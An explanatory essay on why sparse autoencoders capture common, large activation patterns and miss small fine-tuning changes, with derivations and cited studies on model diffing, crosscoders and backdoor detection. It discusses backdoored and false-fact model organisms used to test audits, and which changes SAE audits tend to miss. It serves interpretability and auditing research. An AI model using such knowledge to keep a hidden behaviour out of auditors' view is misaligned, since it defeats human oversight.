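# Why sparse autoencoders favour prominent activation patterns over subtle fine-tuning changes

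## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and from which activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break them down into parts that a person can interpret. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does from its inner workings. Researchers can use them to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on data such as chat transcripts or medical text. But an SAE has a limited dictionary of parts, and its training may fill that dictionary with patterns that are common and large in the model's activations, leaving no entry for a small change. How likely this is depends on which activations the SAE is trained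 on and what the training rewards.

### Activations and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers per token, and that vector is the activation. Researchers most often take activations from the residual stream, a running total that passes through the whole model. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

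$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after the layer. The first added term comes from attention, the component that brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that all the components share. So a single activation from the middle of a model carries a great deal at once: the token itself, the grammar around it, the subject of the text, and anything that fine-tuning has contributed.

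Researchers usually assume that each thing a model represents, such as "this text is in French", has its own direction in the model's activations. A feature is the pattern in the activations that corresponds to one of these things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The paper notes that this is not a trivial claim about neural networks, and SAEs depend on it.

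A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. If a model uses these directions for features, the features interfere, so when one is active, several others look slightly active too. The interference is small if only a few features are active on any one token, and a model can then represent many more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and they demonstrated it by training tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent from four inputs in five, it kept four. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very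 unclear" how far this carries over to real language models.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If a model stores its features this way, the individual entries of an activation mean little, so researchers have to recover the directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) approximates every activation as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token. Many papers also call latents "features", which can be confusing because a model may well represent something that no latent captures.

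In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths $z$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, the $b$ terms are learned constants, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the latents' directions. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

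$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by $\lambda$. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, and the penalty singles out one with few active latents. Finding the sparsest combination is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer encoder instead, partly because it scales and partly because they worried that a more powerful search might recover structure that the model itself cannot use.

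The loss has no term for the model's output, so capturing a pattern that barely changes the activation reduces the loss only slightly, even if that pattern determines what the model writes next. The loss also has no term for a second model.

The dictionary is limited both by its size and by its sparsity budget, which is how many latents may be active on one token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. The number of latents in use can be much smaller than the nominal size, because some stop activating altogether during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% did so when nothing was done to prevent this. SAE designs differ mainly in how they impose the sparsity budget.

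The L1 penalty in the loss above penalises the sum of the latents' strengths. It is used instead of a count of active latents because a count would provide no gradient for training. The number of active latents is not fixed, so a latent becomes active wherever it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also pushes every strength towards zero, including those that were already correct, a side effect called shrinkage.

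TopK drops the penalty. Instead, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error plus, in practice, a small term to revive dead latents. Dropping the penalty removes the shrinkage, and setting $k$ lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly, but every token gets the same number, whether it is simple or complicated.

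*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosens that rule by keeping the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ tokens. Tokens still use $k$ latents on average, but in the paper's tests some used only one and others more than 80. During training, a weak strength on one token can be dropped in favour of a strong one on a different token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch.

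Researchers usually report how well a dictionary works as the fraction of variance explained, for which *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the formula

$$1 - \frac{\sum_k \|x_k - \hat{x}_k\|^2}{\sum_k \|x_k - \mu\|^2},$$

with $\mu$ the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The measure weights every direction by its variance, which can make it nearly blind to small things. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a stark case: their SAEs on the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance and yet left 33% of the variance outside a single dominant direction unexplained. Both figures can hold because everything outside that direction adds up to only about a tenth of a percent of the total. A near-perfect score therefore says very little about whether a dictionary has caught a subtle change.

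### Four ways to look for what fine-tuning changed

The base model is the model before the additional training, and the fine-tuned model is the model after it. Fine-tuning is narrow when the additional data cover only one restricted subject or behaviour. For example, a company might train a general-purpose chat model only on documents about precise cake baking. The model would still answer questions about tax much as it did before, but it would have learned a good deal about cakes, some of it possibly wrong. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) includes a real model of this kind, which learned false baking facts from synthetic documents. This model is a model organism, meaning that researchers deliberately gave it a known peculiarity so that they could check a detection method against the right answer.

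Because the two models have the same architecture, one can run both on the same text and subtract, token by token and layer by layer:

$$\delta = x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}.$$

This is the activation difference. An SAE can enter the comparison in four ways, and they differ in when, if ever, anyone subtracts anything.

1. Train an SAE on one model, here the fine-tuned one, and look through its latents for anything odd. This involves no difference at any step.
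2. Train an SAE on one model, usually the base model, then pass both models' activations through it and compare the latent strengths. The difference comes after training.
3. Train one dictionary on both models jointly. This is a crosscoder, which rebuilds both activations from a single set of strengths. Training involves no subtraction, and researchers afterwards compare how long each latent's direction is in the two models.
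4. Subtract first, and train the dictionary on $\delta$. This is a diff-SAE, the only one of the four in which the difference comes before training.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the crosscoder, also describes comparing latent strengths. For a given prompt, this comparison can identify latents that are active in the fine-tuned model but inactive in the base model. They say this shows how the fine-tuned model uses concepts the base model already had in new contexts, whereas the crosscoder describes the change through concepts specific to one model. They left open which description is more natural, and when.

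A little algebra shows what comparing strengths can miss. Write each activation as its reconstruction plus an error $e$. The constant terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

$$\delta = \sum_i \left(z_i^{\text{ft}} - z_i^{\text{base}}\right) d_i + \left(e^{\text{ft}} - e^{\text{base}}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. The comparison displays the sum and nothing else. If fine-tuning pushes activations in a direction that the dictionary covers badly, most of the push lands in the error term, perhaps with a faint smear across the strengths of latents that point roughly the same way. The subtraction is exact, but it comes too late to affect which directions the dictionary contains.

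### The claim, and what kind of claim it is

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared crosscoders with diff-SAEs on a small model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue in the prompt switches on. The diff-SAEs isolated the backdoor far better. Kumar argues that crosscoders do worse because the backdoor in their input has to compete with everything else the two models represent, and concludes, "Without explicit difference computation, sparse coding allocates features [latents] to more prominent patterns."

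Kumar offered this as one of several possible explanations for a result and did not test it. The experiment did not examine which patterns the crosscoder's latents represented, and Kumar did not train an SAE on one model alone, although the sentence, read literally, covers that case too. The activation difference was between 0.6% and 5.3% of activation variance, depending on the layer and the fine-tuning method. This shows that the change was small, but not that the crosscoder missed it for that reason. Kumar also suggests another possible cause, the L1 penalty used in the crosscoders. Earlier work by Minder and colleagues found that this penalty distorts crosscoders in particular, so a BatchTopK version might close some of the gap.

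Kumar does not define "prominent" in the discussion. The loss suggests measuring a feature's prominence by the reconstruction error it would cause if no latent captured it. This is roughly how often the feature occurs times the square of its size. Under this definition, the claim is about which features a squared-error loss favours, and one can try to derive it.

If someone trains an SAE on the cake-baking model and finds no trace of the false facts, there are two possible explanations, and the claim concerns only the first. There may be a capacity problem, where the dictionary has no latent for the false facts because other patterns took all the places. Or there may be an identification problem, where the dictionary has a latent that is active on just the right sentences, but nothing distinguishes it from a million others as a product of fine-tuning. It may look no different from an ordinary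 latent for recipes, which the base model would have had too.

Kumar's sentence is about capacity. That experiment picked the best latent using labels for which prompts contained the trigger, so not knowing where to look cannot explain the crosscoder's failure. In practice, an auditor seldom has such labels, and one who does may not need an SAE. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. They argue that SAEs are useful when nobody can name the concept in advance, because the dictionary supplies a list of candidates. An auditor looking for an unknown effect of fine-tuning is in that situation, where both capacity and not knowing where to look are problems.

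Comparing latent strengths across the base and fine-tuned models helps an auditor identify the latents that behave differently after fine-tuning, but it doesn't make room in the dictionary for a missing latent. A larger dictionary might make that room, but without a comparison to the base model, it also gives the auditor more latents to search.

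## Why does the training objective favour prominent patterns?

Training adjusts a dictionary to lower its loss, so a feature is likely to get a latent if using the latent for that feature lowers the loss more than using it for something else. One can calculate this reduction exactly for a feature that overlaps with no others. The result supports Kumar's claim in a simplified setting, though real activations differ from it in several ways.

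### What one latent is worth

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length $a$ (the feature's magnitude), always in the same direction, on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and adds nothing on the rest. Suppose also that no other latent points even partly in that direction. Without a latent for the feature, the feature adds $a^2$ to the squared error on each of those tokens, and so $pa^2$ to the average loss.

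Now add a latent with exactly the right direction, and let $s$ be its strength when the feature is present. The direction has length one, since otherwise training could escape the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. The feature's share of the loss becomes

$$p\left[(a-s)^2 + \lambda s\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $s = a - \lambda/2$. Substituting this back leaves a loss of $p(\lambda a - \lambda^2/4)$, so the latent saves

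$$pa^2 - p\left(\lambda a - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the formula gives a negative $s$, which the ReLU rules out. The best strength is then zero, and the latent does not reduce the loss, however common the feature is. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same constant reduction in strength for a single feature. The threshold depends on how the loss is defined. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) halves the squared error, which moves the threshold to $\lambda$.

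The frequency $p$ doesn't appear in the threshold. It scales the saving but doesn't change its sign, so an isolated feature above the threshold is always worth a spare latent, however rare the feature is. Rarity matters only when latents or another resource is limited.

There is decent evidence that an L1 penalty lowers the strengths of active latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) kept each trained SAE's choice of active latents fixed and re-optimised only their strengths. The strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average in the SAE with an L1 penalty, but the average did not change in the TopK SAE.

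*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* reports a similar test on Pythia-70m, a small language model. The test retrained SAE decoders without the penalty. Weaker latents grew by a larger factor, as the derivation predicts (a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of strength). The derivation also predicts that frequency makes no difference, but more frequent latents grew more (a correlation of 0.79). So the one-feature formula roughly captures the effect of magnitude but misses an effect of frequency. Both tests cover only latents that exist, so they can't show which features failed to get one.

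### A worked example

If we ignore the penalty, a latent is worth $pa^2$, the feature's prominence. Suppose the base and fine-tuned models share a pattern that appears on 1% of tokens with magnitude 10, and fine-tuning adds a change that appears on 0.1% of tokens with magnitude 1. A latent for the shared pattern is worth $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$, while a latent for the change is worth $0.001 \times 1^2 = 0.001$, a thousand times less. The change's rarity accounts for a factor of 10, and its smaller magnitude, which is squared, accounts for a factor of 100. At 0.1% of tokens, the change would need a magnitude of about 32 to match the shared pattern.

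These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the penalty puts small features at a further disadvantage. With $\lambda = 1$, the shared pattern's latent reduces the training loss by about 0.9 and the change's latent reduces it by 0.00025, a ratio of roughly 3,600. With $\lambda = 2$ or more, a latent for the change doesn't reduce the loss.

A dictionary can hold both patterns, so a ratio of a thousand doesn't by itself prevent the change from getting a latent. The best dictionary includes the change if the number of other uses of a latent that would save more than 0.001 is smaller than the number of dictionary entries.

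Another use for a latent is to describe the shared pattern more finely. Suppose the pattern comes in two equally common varieties, and a single latent pointing midway between them leaves an error of magnitude 1 every time. Giving each variety its own latent removes that error and lowers the average squared error by $0.01 \times 1^2 = 0.01$. That is ten times the reduction from a latent for the fine-tuning change, even though the dictionary had already captured the shared pattern quite well.

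### Entries, active slots and training signal

An SAE's dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and one prominent pattern can use up many of them. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, between 70% and 99.9% of activation variance lies along a single direction. One latent could cover that direction, but their SAEs used 38 to 106 latents that point only partly along it and whose other components can cancel out. The TopK loss doesn't penalise how strongly latents activate, so it doesn't favour using one latent over many.

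Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training. The error on everything else fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. This is direct evidence that a dominant pattern can make a dictionary worse at representing everything else, though usually not by much. The number of latents freed does not by itself explain the improvement. In GPT-2, initialising one latent along the dominant direction cut the median number of latents devoted to that direction from 65 to one, yet the error on everything else rose slightly, from 14.9% to 16.5%.

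TopK also limits how many latents can be active on each token. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, keeping a latent of magnitude $a$ active reduces the token's squared error by $a^2$, so keeping the $k$ largest minimises the loss. If $k$ other features on a token have larger magnitudes than the fine-tuning change, the latent for that change is set to zero there, even if its direction is perfect. The same latent might stay active on a simple token with few strong features. BatchTopK removes that advantage because it selects the largest activations across a whole batch. An L1 penalty instead sets a latent to zero when its magnitude would be below $\lambda/2$.

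Both kinds of cut-off apply to each latent separately, so it matters whether a change has one direction or many. For example, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ sets the threshold at 0.25. A change of magnitude 1 along a single direction keeps a strength of 0.75. If the same change spreads evenly over 16 perpendicular directions, each with its own latent, its magnitude along each is 0.25 and the penalty removes all of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a more general result for a behaviour that comes with a stable cue and also varies in many other dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, the part of the variation that L1 decoding recovers shrinks exponentially, while the cue can remain. The proof covers an idealised decoding step with a fixed dictionary, not how an SAE learns the dictionary.

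Training signal is the third thing that can run short. A ReLU passes no gradient to an inactive latent, so the main loss updates a latent only on tokens where it is active. Delisle and Tan used batches of 4,096 tokens, in which a feature with a frequency of 0.1% appears about four times. Their training text had 5 million tokens, so a feature that appears on one token in a million would have about five distinct occurrences. If a latent's input falls below zero on every token, the latent stops learning and stays dead unless something revives it. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that hard cut-offs such as TopK make this problem worse.

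Revival methods help a good deal. Gao and colleagues used one to reduce the share of dead latents to 7% in their dictionary of 16 million, whereas only 12 million of the 34 million latents stayed alive in an earlier dictionary they cite. But in their GPT-4 experiments, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew more slowly than the number of latents, roughly as that number to the power 0.65. If that continued with $k$ fixed, a dictionary ten times as large would train on about 4.5 times as many tokens, and the average latent would be active on fewer than half as many. Gao and colleagues say the trend must break at some point, because otherwise the signal per latent would approach zero.

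Latents can also die for reasons other than rare features. Chaudhry and colleagues generated synthetic activations from a known dictionary and varied only how much its directions overlapped. With no overlap, all the SAE designs worked reasonably well. With heavy overlap and no revival method, over 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs died at typical sparsity levels. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that the dictionary's geometry, and not just a lack of varied data, causes latents to die.

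*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, found that dead latents became more common when the sparsity budget was low, even with a method for reviving them. Many of these latents still activated occasionally, which the paper takes as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), revival methods substantially improved how well standard SAEs recovered known features from synthetic data. That experiment had as many latents as features, so at least some of the failures without revival methods came from the training procedure rather than a shortage of latents. A feature can therefore lack a latent even when having one would improve the training objective.

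### Dividing a fixed number of latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn the competition for entries into an explicit model. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature, that the latent's direction lies in the space which that feature occupies, and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. The errors for different features then add up without interacting, and the best dictionary of $N$ latents solves

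$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots} \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on tokens where it is present.

In the simplest case, each feature is either absent or present with magnitude 1. A feature without a latent adds a loss of 1 whenever it is present. Michaud and colleagues assume that one latent reconstructs the feature perfectly, which leaves only the penalty $\lambda$. A second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further. The first latent for feature $i$ therefore reduces the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$ on average, and the best dictionary of $N$ latents gives one to each of the $N$ most frequent features. This reduction differs slightly from the one derived above because Michaud and colleagues don't let the strength shrink, but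 the ranking is the same. A larger dictionary adds features in order of frequency, which agrees with evidence from real dictionaries of different sizes.

If the features also differ in magnitude, the same argument gives a ranking by $p_i a_i^2$ instead, at least when the penalty is small. Kumar's sentence is correct in this idealised setting. When there are more features than latents, the latents go to the most prominent features, and a rare, small fine-tuning change is among the last to get one.

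A feature may have more than one dimension, though. If a model arranged the days of the week around a circle, "day of the week" would be a single two-dimensional feature whose values lie on a curve. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold. When they trained L1-penalised SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as they added latents, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. The circle took up dozens of latents before the improvement stopped.

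Whether subdividing a manifold crowds out rare features depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra latent shrinks. Suppose the loss on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Adding a latent to the manifold then reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while adding one for the $i$-th feature reduces it by an amount proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, the benefit shrinks more slowly on the manifold, and most latents in a large enough dictionary end up there.

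When every feature is a manifold of this kind and $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}.$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large would capture only five times as many features. If $\alpha$ is below $\beta$, the number of features captured grows in proportion to the number of latents.

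A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation in which the most frequent feature was a manifold and every other feature was discrete. With $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, a simulated dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features. Each discrete feature uses one latent, so about 97 million latents went to subdividing the manifold. The simulation calculates the best allocation under the model's assumptions and involves no trained SAE.

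It isn't clear that real SAEs behave like this. In experiments on individual synthetic manifolds, Michaud and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at about 0.05 for points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions. But they consider it more realistic for a feature's intensity to vary too, so that the points fill a thick shell. For these shells, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They call this probably the strongest argument against manifolds causing trouble in practice.

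The other exponent, $\alpha$, is also hard to estimate. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, by how often they activate, and found that frequency fell as rank to a power between −0.57 and −0.74. They read this as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, they define frequency as falling with rank to the power $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative for the measured powers. I would therefore not rely on these measurements as evidence that $\beta$ is below $\alpha$.

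If many latents were subdividing one manifold, their directions would be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope and found no large group of nearly parallel latents. In SAEs for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, a meaningful fraction of latents did have a nearly parallel neighbour, but these could be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues say they "do not resolve" which regime real SAEs are in.

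### Where the assumptions fail

Real features overlap, so the reductions in error from different latents don't add up. If the latents already active on a token can reconstruct a fraction $c^2$ of a feature's squared length, adding a latent for that feature reduces the expected squared error by only $pa^2(1-c^2)$. For example, if a fine-tuning change has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a direction already in use, a separate latent reduces the error by about a third as much as it would without the overlap. The dictionary would represent part of the change with latents for other features.

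A single latent can also capture a fine-tuning change along with a prominent feature that occurs with it. Suppose fine-tuning on false baking facts adds a vector of magnitude 1 whenever a "recipe" feature of magnitude 10 is present. The recipe latent's direction can rotate by about six degrees to reconstruct both, so a separate latent wouldn't reduce the reconstruction error further. The reconstruction then includes the change, but no latent represents it separately.

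If the change appears on only some recipe tokens, one latent can't rebuild every case exactly, and the best compromise is for its direction to tilt only partway toward the change. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows this for an SAE with one latent and two features, one of which appears only when the other does. The loss has one minimum, where the latent's direction lies between the common feature alone and the sum of the two. When the SAEs in the paper's tests had as many latents as features, they learned the true features despite correlations, so this is another problem caused by having too few latents.

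The pressure to keep few latents active also causes absorption. *SAEBench* (2025) describes how this can happen when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The SAE may learn one latent for pigs and another for mammals except pigs, so that only one latent has to be active on a pig. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for two such features, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty while reconstruction stays perfect.

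This can help a small change get into the dictionary. In the baking example, separate latents for "recipe" and "false fact" would have strengths of 10 and 1 on a token with both, giving a sparsity penalty of $11\lambda$. A single latent for "recipe with a false fact" would have a strength of about 10.05 and a penalty of $10.05\lambda$. Under TopK, it would also stay active where a latent of strength 1 would drop out. But its direction would be almost the same as the ordinary recipe latent's, so an auditor could easily mistake it for that latent.

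All these calculations describe the dictionary that minimises the loss, but training may not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic features that tend to occur together. None recovered the full set of true features, and none merged features as theory predicts for the best solution. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents pointed far from the true features, and about ten times as many latents were active as should have been. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, but they are a reason to test predictions derived from the loss.

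### High variance and behavioural importance

A dictionary that minimised the loss perfectly could still leave out the patterns that matter most for a model's behaviour, because prominence doesn't measure a pattern's effect on the model's output.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that classified its inputs in two independent ways, one easy and the other a complicated function of the inputs. The network learned both perfectly, and its final layer used them in the same way. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before, and the hard one only about 5%. A method that scores features by variance would score the easy feature about ten times as high, although the network's task depended equally on both.

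Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. The original experiments also varied how common a feature was in the training data, and *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) reports that features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Fine-tuning comes last, so its features might take up less variance than equally important older ones, but this is a conjecture because the experiments did not study the fine-tuning of language models.

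A language model has a limited number of dimensions for representing features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses how a network would allocate them according to each feature's importance for the network's own loss. An SAE allocates its latents according to reconstruction error instead, and the features that matter most for one may not matter most for the other. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power, so the SAE had left out information that was important for prediction.

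One response is to change the objective. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains SAEs to preserve the model's output distribution rather than its activations, and the resulting latents explain the model's performance better than those of ordinary SAEs. This should help SAEs capture features that are small but strongly affect the output. It helps less with rare features, because the loss is still averaged over the training text, and a behaviour that never appears in that text contributes nothing to the loss.

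## What does fine-tuning change in the activations, and how large is the change?

The worked example in the last section used an invented frequency and magnitude for the fine-tuning change. Researchers have measured how far fine-tuning moves real activations, but whether a change gets a latent doesn't depend only on its size. A change that is the same on every token needs no latent, however large it is.

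### Three forms of change

One can write the activation difference on a token as a sum of three terms:

$$\delta = c + g\,d + m\,v.$$

The vector $c$ is an offset that is the same on all text. The base model already uses the direction $d$, and $g$ is how much more strongly the fine-tuned model uses it on this token. The direction $v$ is new, and $m$ is zero unless some condition holds, such as a trigger in the prompt. In the cake-baking model, the offset might be a slight lean towards baking, even in unrelated text. The second term might be a "recipe" feature that now activates on more kinds of text, and the third might represent a false oven temperature only when the text mentions ovens. A real change probably combines all three terms.

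An SAE trained only on the fine-tuned model can absorb the offset $c$ in its constant term, $b_{\text{pre}}$. Adding $c$ to every activation and to $b_{\text{pre}}$ leaves the latent strengths and the reconstruction error unchanged, so an auditor who reads only the latents will not see the offset.

The formula for prominence therefore needs a small correction. The saving of $pa^2$ in the last section assumed that, without a latent, nothing else captures any of the feature. But the constant term can capture its average. If a feature adds a vector of length $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the best constant is $p$ times that vector, which leaves an error of length $(1-p)a$ where the feature is present and $pa$ where it is absent. The average squared error is

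$$p(1-p)^2a^2 + (1-p)p^2a^2 = p(1-p)a^2.$$

This is almost $pa^2$ for rare features, so the earlier ranking still holds, but it is close to zero for a feature that is active on nearly every token. Learning a change of magnitude 1 that appears on 99% of tokens reduces the dictionary's reconstruction error no more than learning one that appears on 1%.

Fine-tuning can also make the model use an existing direction $d$ more strongly. If a dictionary trained on the base model would have a latent for $d$, one trained on the fine-tuned model is likely to have it too, since the latent becomes more useful when $d$ is active on more tokens. But the second dictionary can't be used on its own to identify the change, because it doesn't show that the latent used to be active on fewer tokens.

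Only the third form, a new direction, creates the competition that Kumar describes. A new direction must have its own latent or share one, so its prominence matters. Kumar suggests that the backdoor is a direction of this kind, a fixed vector that the fine-tuned model adds whenever the trigger is present, but doesn't test the equation proposed as an explanation.

### How far the activations move

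Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already trained for chat, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school maths problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools in a fixed format. Chopra used 2,000 examples for each of the first three tasks and only 50 for the fourth, then compared activations before and after training on held-out examples of the same task, at three of the model's 26 layers.

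The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, which Google had trained on the original model, and measured the similarity of the latent strengths. The table shows both measures at the end of training, using the largest SAE (262,144 latents) for the second.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | Latent strengths, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
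|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

A cosine similarity of 0.96 is a larger change than it seems. If two vectors have equal length and cosine similarity $s$, the squared length of their difference is $2(1-s)$ times the squared length of either one. At a similarity of 0.96, the ratio is 8%, so the difference vector is more than a quarter as long as the activation. At 0.999, the ratio is 0.2%. Kumar's variance ratios of 0.64% to 5.33% fall between these two values, though they measure variance rather than squared length.

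Raw similarity can also make a change look small when both models' activations share a large component. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction can account for most of the variance in a model's middle layers. If one such direction made up 90% of an activation's squared length and fine-tuning didn't change it, an overall similarity of 0.96 would mean a similarity of only 0.6 in the rest of the activation. Chopra's measurements don't separate out a dominant direction, so it isn't clear how large this effect is in Gemma 3 1B.

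The fall in latent similarity may mean, as Chopra argues, that fine-tuning altered what the activations represent much more than raw similarity suggests. But the SAE itself may cause some of the fall. Each latent in these SAEs has a threshold below which its strength is zero, so a small change in an activation can switch a latent on or off. A dictionary of 262,144 entries may also contain many latents with similar directions, so a slight rotation could switch one off and a similar one on. Moving each activation as far as fine-tuning did, but in a random direction, would show how much of the fall comes from the SAE. Chopra doesn't report this control.

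Chopra avoids this problem by analysing the differences themselves. After subtracting the average difference, Chopra looked for the directions along which the remainder varied most. The leading direction accounted for 68% to 89% of that variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. Subtracting the average removes any constant offset, so these figures apply to the second and third forms of change. They suggest that the change is larger in late layers but spread over many directions, and spreading a change of a given size over more directions makes it more vulnerable to an L1 penalty.

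By both similarity measures in the table, the safety-trained copy changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as the other three copies did. In the same study, Chopra claims that safety training, unlike the other three tasks, concentrates its effects in early layers. Chopra counted 30 latents that safety training flipped on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the analysis picks the ten most affected latents for each direction of change that it flags as unusual, so the counts show only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

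### Old features in new contexts

If fine-tuning only changes activations along existing directions, a dictionary trained on the base model should still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations, but with different latent strengths. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the base models using ordinary web text. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token.

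Switching the text from web pages to chat transcripts, while keeping the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added only another 2% to 3%, so the unfamiliar text affected the SAEs' reconstruction more than the fine-tuning did. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better, despite using a quarter as many training tokens. The Qwen SAEs' reconstruction worsened very little at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

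Full chat training can change activations substantially, even on text that has nothing to do with chat. Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the cosine similarity between the two models' activations was below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. By the formula above, if the two activations have equal length, the squared length of their difference on such a token is at least a fifth of the squared length of either activation.

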